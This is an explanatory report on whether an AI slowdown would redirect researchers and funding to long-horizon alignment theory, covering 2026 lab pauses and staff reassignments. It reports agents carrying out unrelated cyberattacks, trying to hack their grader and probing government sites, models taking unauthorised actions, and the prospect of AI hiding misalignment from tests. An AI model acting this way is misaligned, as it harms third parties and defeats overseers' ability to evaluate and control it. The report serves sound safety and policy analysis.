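# Whether talent and funding would shift to slow alignment agendas during an AI slowdown

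## What is a slow alignment agenda, and what counts as a slowdown?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what people intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their rules, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, points out that it is difficult to understand or control what the trained systems are trying to do.

Most alignment research deals with current AI systems or their immediate successors. A smaller part, largely mathematics and philosophy, seeks an understanding that would hold for far more capable AI, and its researchers expect to need many years. If frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) keeps improving at its present speed, their results may come too late to be useful. This is one reason people give for slowing AI down, but the extra time would help this research only if people used it to work on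 it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2000 that began with technical alignment research, ran into this difficulty early. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had grown pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI for a very long time. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that its theory team was leaving to work independently. A reader asked MIRI why an institute that wants a pause would stop sponsoring the research, given that the benefit of a pause is that people do something in particular with the time.

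### Four slow agendas

A slow alignment agenda is an AI safety research programme, usually theoretical, whose proponents expect it to take many years to become usable.

Agent foundations is the most abstract of these agendas. Its researchers study what goals, agency and reasoning are, so that the answers apply to any advanced AI, whatever it runs on. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, they plan first to work out what it means for an agent to be aligned, then to prove what is impossible and what conditions any aligned system must meet, and eventually to use those results to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. One problem along the way, called "tiling agents", is to find the conditions under which an AI that rewrites itself, or builds its own successor, passes its goals on intact.

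Much of this work is serial: its steps must be done in order, so adding people does not speed it up. For example, somebody has to find the right definition of trust between an agent and its successor before anybody can prove a theorem about it. *A note about differential technological development* identifies serial work, rather than work that many people can share, as the bottleneck in alignment. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* lists agent foundations among the lines of work that have no hope of practical use for decades if humans do them unaided. Sceptics complain that the field's idealised models have produced no testable predictions about real systems, which leaves it open whether the work is progressing slowly or not at all.

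It is active nonetheless. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, invited about 35 people to a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series (*Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*). Gietelink Oldenziel also announced three further cohorts of Iliad's fellowship, all starting before the end of the year.

The learning-theoretic agenda, led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, has a narrower aim: to develop a mathematical theory of agents good enough to prove, under stated assumptions, that a given method of aligning an AI works. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* gives a reason for wanting the mathematics. Questions such as what it means to have goals are easy to discuss in ordinary language, but ordinary language is too imprecise to settle them.

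Existing learning theory mostly studies learners that can recover from their mistakes, but an AI in the world may encounter dangerous, irreversible events, which Kosoy calls traps in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. The theory also tends to assume that one of the hypotheses the learner considers is true. That assumption fails when two learners try to predict each other, since each would need a full model of a learner as complex as itself. Kosoy's group works on both gaps and on a third, which is how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts. This may explain why deep learning works as well as it does. Each of these problems is a research field in its own right, and the group Kosoy describes has two members. The 2026 *Conference Program* lists *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which Kosoy presented at COLT, a conference on learning theory,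 so this agenda is also still active.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies systems closer to the ones labs build. A neural network is a huge calculation that training adjusts until the outputs look right. People find out how it behaves by running it on tests, but a model can pass every test and still behave disastrously in a rare situation. ARC wants to predict behaviour from the network's inner workings instead, and calls such a prediction a mechanistic estimate.

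The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea with whole numbers. Suppose we want to know whether the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. A sampler adds up the scores of m numbers and divides by m, assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts with zero as the best guess, because neither score seems favoured and one number's score gives no information about another's. After checking m numbers, it divides the sum of their scores by 2³⁰ instead of m, because those scores give no reason to change the guess of zero for the other numbers. By the same rule, a million harmless answers from an AI do not justify concluding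 that the rest will be harmless.

If the starting argument is wrong, the estimate can be badly off. ARC bets that every such error has a reason that someone can find and feed into the estimator. ARC eventually plans to watch a network during training, note each piece of structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably small.

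The Alignment Research Center (ARC) already has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, but this success does not yet extend to trained networks. ARC concedes that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure, has spent little time on real-world data, and will need years before it can test its ideas about what a model should be aligned to. One objection in the debate over *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that the method must reliably explain scheming (a model pretending to share its developers' aims) without wasting effort on countless other quirks that matter just as little to the model's performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the group's answers were much clearer and bolder in 2026 than the year before, though not necessarily more comforting. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director,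 who also returned in 2026, gives the most ambitious version of the agenda about a 10% chance of succeeding before AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete.

Programmes for mathematically guaranteed safety check an AI's output rather than its inner workings. This requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a certificate that the output meets the specification. For an AI that controls a power grid, the specification might be an upper bound on the probability of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.

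The largest public example is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The hard part is modelling real systems. A power grid mixes switches, continuous physics, chance and perhaps a neural network, and engineers describe each of these in a different mathematical language. *Safeguarded AI*, by programme director Ammann, describes the search for one language that can express them all. It compares this ambition with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which later became the basis for an ecosystem of database software. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, and Ammann expects the most consequential applications to come from other people after that.

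### Where near-term safety work begins

Near-term safety work covers security, monitoring, testing and alignment training for current models or the next ones, with results expected within about two years. *Returning to ARC* sorts most current alignment research into three groups: efforts to understand how training produces bad behaviour and adjust the training, controls that would stop a misbehaving model from doing harm, and better ways to detect problems. ARC's director thinks well of all this work but estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Slow agendas are largely meant to prepare for that case.

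Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time workers were adjusting the behaviour of models through training, compared with three on the learning-theoretic agenda. But fast and slow agendas differ by degree, and a programme can move from one to the other, as ARIA's Safeguarded AI did in November 2025. ARIA had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI for the programme, but dropped the plan because frontier models were improving so fast that it expected them to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, saying that shorter timelines called for an earlier impact. The agency moved £18 million into tools and made cybersecurity the initial focus for applications. Slower AI progress might lengthen programmes' horizons, but ARIA's decision is evidence only that fast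 progress can shorten them.

ARC's programme is mixed in another way. The group can give academics the work of finding estimators for new kinds of network, and its director sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months if its central bet is going to fail. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is also mixed. Researchers in its most ambitious branch hope for explanations good enough to train against, much as ARC does, while others use lightweight versions of the same tools to catch misbehaviour in today's models.

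The "many years" are years of human effort, so AI may also shorten them. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an unfinished theory has value because future AIs could develop it further, and would do so better if humans had already clarified the questions. One reader guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such work about tenfold, because it takes time away from work on existing systems. Another doubted that labs would have their AIs work on a theory that lab leaders don't respect, and a third replied that outsiders can use publicly available models to do so. ARC is already automating part of its technical work, but its director warns that AI's conceptual research, the kind agent foundations needs most, may remain "slop" that is polished to look good in the short term.

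### Four kinds of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier AI improves. A pause temporarily stops the training of more capable frontier models. Pacing, a word the labs have used since 2026, slows the gains without stopping them. How long a slowdown lasts and who can end it matter most for research.

| Kind | Length | Who imposes it | What happens to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
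| Lab delay | Weeks, sometimes months | One lab, on itself | That lab holds back a model or a training run; its rivals carry on |
| Coordinated pacing | A year or two | Several labs, by agreement | Training continues at a lower speed |
| Legal growth limit | As long as the law stands | A national government | Training continues under a ceiling |
| International halt | A decade or more | Governments, by treaty | Training of more capable models stops |

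A lab can slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes one version of this as "burning a lead", in which a lab that is ahead uses its lead to work on safety. It has only until its competitors catch up. A lab could also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research, but the labs still racing would keep creating the danger.

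Agreements avoid this problem if each party trusts the others to keep them. In Carlsmith's toy case with two countries, the risk of extinction is 10% if neither rushes to superhuman AI, 50% if one rushes and wins, and 60% if its competitor wins. A country has reason to rush if it expects its competitor to, but may do better to hold back if it expects restraint, even without a mechanism to enforce the deal. So an agreement on pacing could last for years or collapse within a week, depending on what the parties believe about each other.

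A law is harder to abandon. It could cap the computing power used for training, or aim to spread as much progress as was made in 2025 over five or ten years. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about national regulation but sees more difficulty in getting other countries to follow.

Only an international halt comes close to the timescale of the slowest agendas. Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI favour such a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect it to begin with a short-term pause, perhaps in the United States alone, that would give time to build the means of enforcing a moratorium of years or decades. The moratorium would end once researchers had justified confidence that they could proceed safely, which might take decades of dedicated work. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's director expects a delay of only months or years, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than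 not even after dramatic evidence of danger.

Slowdowns of equal length can also differ in what they let researchers do. A ban on nearly all AI development could stop the very alignment research it was meant to allow time for, a problem Carlsmith raises with the most extreme proposals. Such a ban would most affect work on monitoring and training new models, and least affect agent foundations, which needs hardly any computing power.

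### Who decides, and where effort can go

Three groups decide where effort goes. Labs assign tasks and computing power to their staff. Researchers choose what to specialise in and whom to work for, and can leave. Funders, including foundations, government agencies and private donors, pay for most of the work outside the labs. Kosoy lists five funding sources for one year's spending of about $400,000.

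During a slowdown, a researcher or a dollar can go to one of five places:

1. the same work as before;
2. near-term safety work;
3. slow alignment agendas;
4. other AI work, which includes products, policy and capabilities research (research that makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety);
5. another field altogether.

The list tracks movement, so a theorist who carries on counts as doing the same work as before, and only newcomers count as a shift towards slow agendas. The three groups can move separately. When MIRI turned from theory to policy in 2024, its money and attention went to other AI work, while its agent foundations researchers left and continued their research.

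## What do supporters and critics of a slowdown expect researchers to do with the time?

Most people who want to slow AI down say that alignment research needs more time, but they differ on what researchers should do with it. Some want researchers to study existing models. Others want them to build AIs trustworthy enough to take over most of the research, and others want to halt frontier AI for however many decades the problem takes. One prominent critic expected that a pause would send the field back to theory and that the results would be bad.

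### Studying the models that already exist

In 2023 a widely read open letter asked AI labs to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, so anyone who wanted to find out why an AI agent deceives its developers had no such agent to examine. Amodei compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His own view of how to use the time also matters for what a large lab does, because he is the chief executive of Anthropic.

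Researchers now have plenty of bad behaviour to study. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

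The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four things that Amodei expects the time to help with: "operational excellence" (roughly, making fewer mistakes in how a lab trains, releases and safeguards its models), alignment with human values, interpretability, and testing. "Alignment" could include theory, which isn't listed separately, but Amodei's reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023 is that researchers finally have the right models to experiment on. This reason doesn't apply to agent foundations, whose researchers don't experiment on models and could have used a pause in 2023 just as well. Near-term safety work also takes about a year or two, which is too short for most slow agendas. Slower work is most likely to be included under interpretability, because the ambitious branch of that field has long-term aims.

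In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The third reason matters most for slow agendas, because someone who expects current methods to work if labs apply them carefully has little reason to move people to replacing them.

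The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He thinks Amodei has to believe that good execution and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. So the disagreement over how to use the time is partly about whether existing methods will keep working.

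Other supporters of some kind of slowdown also put practical work first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would slow down only if the automation of AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. Governments would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to either making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster, which means near-term safety work or products. The group is not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

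Paul Christiano's case is more surprising because he leads ARC, which pursues one of the slow agendas. In his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that we should probably slow down now because the world lacks the security, governance and risk management it would need to slow down later, when it matters most. The host, Rob Wiblin, describes ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. That research would benefit from a slowdown, but Christiano's argument does not depend on that benefit.

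Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, comes closer to giving a reason for theory. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), he says that the labs' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. The interview also covers whether governments should slow AI while researchers work out which methods to trust. Tests on current models can only partly settle which methods to trust, because models beyond human level do not exist yet. A theory that covered those models would help if researchers could produce it in time.

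### Handing the research to AIs

A longer slowdown might seem to suit slow agendas better. The most detailed plan for one is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Other countries join, each country can verify what the others are doing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The deal makes all AI research public, which would let outsiders see how labs train their models.

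ITmedia's *Avoiding ruin from AI requires a US–China agreement*, a summary in Japanese, describes the stages. In 2029 the United States and China pause the development of new models but keep using the old ones. Between 2030 and 2035 they let AI improve, up to the level of the best human experts. They hold it there until 2039 while researchers complete alignment methods, both for reliably producing honest, altruistic AIs and for checking that the AIs are safe. From 2040 they relax the limits, and AIs help to check their successors.

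That is about a decade of extra time, and AIs would do most of the research. In an interview from Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans were working on the problem. He hopes to get to AIs that are as good as human researchers and are in fact aligned. A billion of them, thinking at 100 times human speed, could plausibly finish in a few years.

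For slow agendas, the speed in that example matters more than the number of researchers, because much of the work is serial. A billion researchers may be little better than a hundred, but an AI running at 100 times human speed would finish a ten-year chain of reasoning in about five weeks. If Kokotajlo is right, the theoretical work might get done during the slowdown without many human researchers moving into it.

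Humans would first have to make sure that the AIs were trustworthy, and Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this would take more than a few months. A clever misaligned AI might realise that it was misaligned and hide this for as long as it needed to, so passing tests would be weak evidence that it was trustworthy. AI might also change fundamentally several times on the way to superintelligence, and at some of those points developers might have to stop, reassess and start training again with a different design. Making AI safe may also require extra time or computing power. If the problem were still unsolved at the end, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely.

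The same group has written a more technical alignment roadmap, which it calls a very rough draft, for a much less favourable situation named Plan C. In Plan C, one responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and has to decide how to use the lead. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company should by default keep improving its models until they can automate both AI development and safety research. It should then pause, use most of its remaining lead to make those models trustworthy, and hand over to them.

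Supporters of a later pause argue that better AI would make each month of it produce more safety research. Suppose today's AI doubled the speed of safety research and next year's multiplied it by ten. A six-month pause now would produce a year's worth of research, and the same pause next year would produce five years' worth. On this reasoning, a company with a short lead should not use it up early to give human theorists more time.

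Two complications leave more room for human theory. First, conceptual research is hard to check, and AIs may be comparatively bad at it. If safety turns out to depend on such research, AIs will be able to automate most other AI development long before they can safely take over this work. Second, the roadmap expects human understanding to limit progress during the pause more than AI ability does, because people will have to follow the AIs' research well enough to know that it is right. Someone who had spent years on agent foundations would be better able to check a new theory of agency than someone who had spent them on monitoring.

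In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors acknowledged part of this difficulty. The author thinks AIs may become philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems, and that using them to do so is basically right. But making AIs that competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and the author wished the team had thought about this more carefully. If AIs fall short, Plan A would need human theorists, who otherwise have little role in it.

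### A halt of decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all members of MIRI's governance team, propose a longer stop in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without making others comply, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Of these three arrangements, only the global one would give the slowest agendas the time their researchers say they need.

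The treaty would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Researchers could keep using models of that size, because the treaty preserves access to current AI, but they could not train new ones. The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms and data would still allow some progress under the ceiling by making models more capable for the same amount of computing.

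A small research group could still train small models to test ideas without asking permission. The treaty would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

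The research bans, which Scher and colleagues describe as narrowly targeted, would cover work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Testing existing models would probably remain legal, as would most work on understanding their inner workings and most of agent foundations, which has little to do with training better models. Theories of learning are harder to classify. If Kosoy's group explained why deep learning works so well, the explanation might also show how to train a capable model with less computing power, which the treaty is meant to prevent. A strict regulator could therefore ban some slow alignment research along with the capabilities research.

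The treaty's four main components are its governing body, controls on chips, restrictions on research, and enforcement. None of these is a programme of alignment research, so labs, governments and donors would have to decide separately to fund the permitted work, and researchers would have to decide to do it.

In their research agenda, also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher say that the question of what to do during a moratorium can mostly wait. This makes some sense, because spending two years of a thirty-year halt deciding how to use it would be a small loss, whereas a halt that nobody has prepared for may never begin. But the halt they describe starts with a short pause, and if that pause collapsed before anyone had decided how to use it, slow agendas would have gained very little.

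### The fear of an alignment "winter"

In a 2023 essay against a pause, Nora Belrose argued that the extra time would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they test it and fix what goes wrong. A pause would cut this process short. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4, the leading model at the time, pretty well, but during a pause researchers couldn't test ideas meant for stronger models.

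Belrose's evidence was the period before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and were, in effect, already in a pause. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI, then a leader in the field, later conceded that its efforts had failed. Stuart Russell's programme on "assistance games", in which an AI has to learn what a person wants while helping them, had come to look mostly irrelevant to deep learning. The methods that made chatbots helpful and less harmful, such as training on human ratings of their answers, came from people working with real language models.

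Belrose's more serious criticism was that the theory had left the field with several false ideas, including the idea that advanced AIs would rigidly maximise some fixed goal. Belrose expected that in another pause, researchers would again come to accept plausible but false speculation, because no experiment could refute it. Some good work would continue, but Belrose expected progress to stall overall.

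The first reply is that the period before 2020 was a poor test of theory, because very few people worked on alignment then and they had only a few years. Their failure to solve a hard problem is weak evidence about what a larger group could do in several decades. Theory has also received little effort since then compared with work on current models.

This is a better answer to the charge that theory achieved little than to the charge that it misled people. More theorists could produce more mistakes as well as more results, and could make a mistaken consensus harder to shift. Mathematics offers some protection, since a proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but no proof can show that the assumptions describe the AI that people eventually build. Belrose objected to the idea of AIs as maximisers on these grounds, and a theorem about maximisers would not have answered the objection.

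The second reply is that researchers could still study existing models during a pause. They had no such models before 2020, so the comparison with that period is weak. It is weaker still in 2026, because current models act as agents and sometimes deceive people. Amodei and Belrose largely agree about the past, since both think that alignment research suffers without suitable models to study. They reach different conclusions because Amodei is writing about models from which researchers can learn far more. Belrose's view that developers could already align the leading model pretty well would also be hard to defend for the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

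However, a method might work on every model available during a pause and fail on the first more capable one afterwards. Belrose also expected that failure to come when researchers had little time to find out which theories were wrong. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause. Lifting the pause all at once could then make AI much more capable very quickly. Kokotajlo has a similar worry about a deal that breaks down, and to address it, Plan A proposes destroying any data centres built since the deal began.

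The "winter" argument still deserves attention from people who think the danger is grave. Carlsmith suggests that anyone who objects to restraining AI should ask whether they would still object if they believed uncontrolled superintelligence was a real threat. Much of Belrose's essay would fail that test because it relies on optimism about alignment, but the claim that untested theory goes wrong passes. That claim is a stronger objection to a decades-long halt than to a year or two of pacing, because labs would keep training new models during the pacing.

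### Predictions and recommendations

Of these people, only Belrose predicts that a pause would turn researchers towards theory. Belrose bases this prediction on a period when researchers had almost nothing else to work on. A researcher who lost access to new models in 2026 could keep testing, monitoring and interpreting the old ones, and would need another reason to switch to agent foundations.

Plan A combines a recommendation with a conditional forecast. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI 2040* as what should happen, not what will, but the AI Futures Project expects the scenario's effects to follow if governments carry out the plan. One of those effects is that alignment research succeeds by 2040, largely through AI labour, but the forecast does not include human researchers moving into theory. In the interview from Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of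 anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo's overall view is that people will not solve alignment in time. The roadmap also predicts that labs will behave much less reasonably than it advises and increase capabilities too quickly.

MIRI recommends a halt and the dedicated research that would let it end, but doesn't predict who would do that research. Christiano, Fist and Khan also make recommendations, and they emphasise mostly practical uses of the time. Amodei's proposals are recommendations too, but he can carry some of them out, and Anthropic did reassign staff when it slowed down in 2026.

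## Where did the labs move their staff when they slowed down in 2026?

Two frontier labs deliberately slowed down in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model in November. Both moved staff and computing power to safety work in the meantime. Almost all the work they described was near-term and focused on their own systems and next models. Neither appears to have announced new theoretical research.

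### OpenAI from August to October

OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident that summer and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach "Critical", a threshold in the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), right after the incident the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Staff then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement came out.

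Much of the work in those weeks was engineering. Staff built stronger barriers around programs that run code written by AI, cut risky workloads off from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. They also built a monitoring system whose detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

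The alignment work was also practical. OpenAI applied its existing techniques at more stages of training to make models more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit loopholes in how the company grades them. It also promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, which could include slower work, though none of the examples it gave were of that kind.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. According to the newsletter The Deep View, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Heath that the company had moved a significant amount of computing power and researchers to alignment research and monitoring. Altman's account does not include the number of researchers who moved or the teams they came from.

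The figures for computing power are better. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), Adam Gleave, who heads the safety organisation FAR.AI, says that OpenAI's investigation of the incident used over three million GPU-hours to analyse transcripts of what its agents had done. That is equivalent to running about 340 GPUs for a year. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Even the low estimate is at least ten times what Kosoy's group on the learning-theoretic agenda spent in a year. OpenAI could easily have afforded a great deal of theoretical work, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain why it announced none.

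The pause also freed fewer people than the word suggests. According to Fortune, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI separately said that the pause "did not halt all research". Capabilities researchers whose large runs were on hold could therefore often continue with smaller projects. Safety researchers did get one advantage, because OpenAI moved Astra's safety and alignment workloads to more secure systems first, while many others waited.

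People inside and outside OpenAI disagreed about whether this was the right kind of work. Mowshowitz quotes an employee who posts as "roon" and thinks today's alignment problems come from "prosaic failures" and have little to do with philosophical questions. On that view, a theorist could do little to fix them. Mowshowitz welcomed the engineering but doubted that OpenAI could solve the problems ahead while it treated alignment as a practical engineering problem. He thinks alignment also needs philosophy and theory of mind, although he expects practical work to take 99% of the time. Even a lab that agreed with him might therefore move only a few people to theory.

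In an essay in early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, Pachocki warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable, and did not expect researchers to understand language models much better in the near future. For the harder problems, OpenAI's plan centres on building an automated AI researcher, which would then help to develop better safeguards, though Pachocki's two points could also be reasons to pay for more theory.

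Later that month OpenAI paused training again, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of an Axios story, says OpenAI planned to resume only after adding further safeguards. Specialists at OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile working with safety researchers to investigate tens of thousands of incidents from the previous months. An investigation that large can occupy many safety staff who might otherwise have done longer-term research.

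OpenAI was also losing safety staff. At the end of July it disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* links this to the company's plans to go public and to Altman's request that employees cut back on "side quests". Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had been investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, but they called this a pretext and said they were punished for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). So although OpenAI moved researchers to safety in August, it is unclear whether its safety staff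 was any larger by October.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had a smaller slowdown in August. After its models took several unauthorised actions, it suspended some cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments, then resumed most of the training with better monitoring and isolation. Report also describes these events.

The larger one came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

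Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the most detailed account of who moved. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. They went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab moving people out of capabilities research because of a slowdown.

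If "dozens" means about 50, at least 150 people moved. That would be 15% of a research staff of 1,000 but only 5% of a staff of 3,000, and Anthropic did not say which is closer. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang, before leaving OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 signers of a petition for pacing were about 8–10% of everyone working at frontier labs. This would put the total at about 14,000 to 17,000. If a quarter of them worked at Anthropic, which is only an assumption, the 150 would be about 4% of its employees and a larger share of its researchers.

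Even 4% of one lab is a lot of people compared with the number working on slow alignment agendas. Within months, Anthropic moved about four times as many people as Iliad invited to its agent foundations conference in March.

Of the four destinations, only "alignment" could include theory. In the alignment projects Mathur describes, staff improve the environments and data Anthropic trains its models on, and check whether new algorithms would make models less safe or harder to monitor. The security projects are even more practical. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began to replace other companies' software with its own. These jobs suit engineers who know how Anthropic trains and runs its models, and the reassigned staff came from the teams that do this.

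UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that other research continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one advanced model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its staff may not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety research once the company has cleared it for internal use. Safety researchers would therefore have the company's most capable model largely to themselves for up to two weeks. This could help Anthropic's theorists on slow agendas as much as its researchers on near-term work, although two weeks is very little in a programme that needs years.

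The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press story that WPXI carried. One day's trading is weak evidence, though. Amodei called even six weeks "substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

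### The interpretability team's new priorities

On 3 December, three days after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team would focus on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Interpretability teams had been the most likely of the labs' safety teams to use extra time for slow work, since the field's ambitious branch aims for a complete explanation.

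Lindsey's reasons were about which research was working. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into ordinary text were doing well. One such tool, described on Anthropic's team page, involves training Claude to turn a model's internal numbers into readable sentences. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's working systems are already based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

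Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the problems with the ambitious work. In 2023 researchers found that a small network seemed to represent each concept by a particular combination of neurons, and they hoped to map the combinations in larger models. But different teams that mapped the same AI got different results. A combination that supposedly meant "God" could also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to the idea. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

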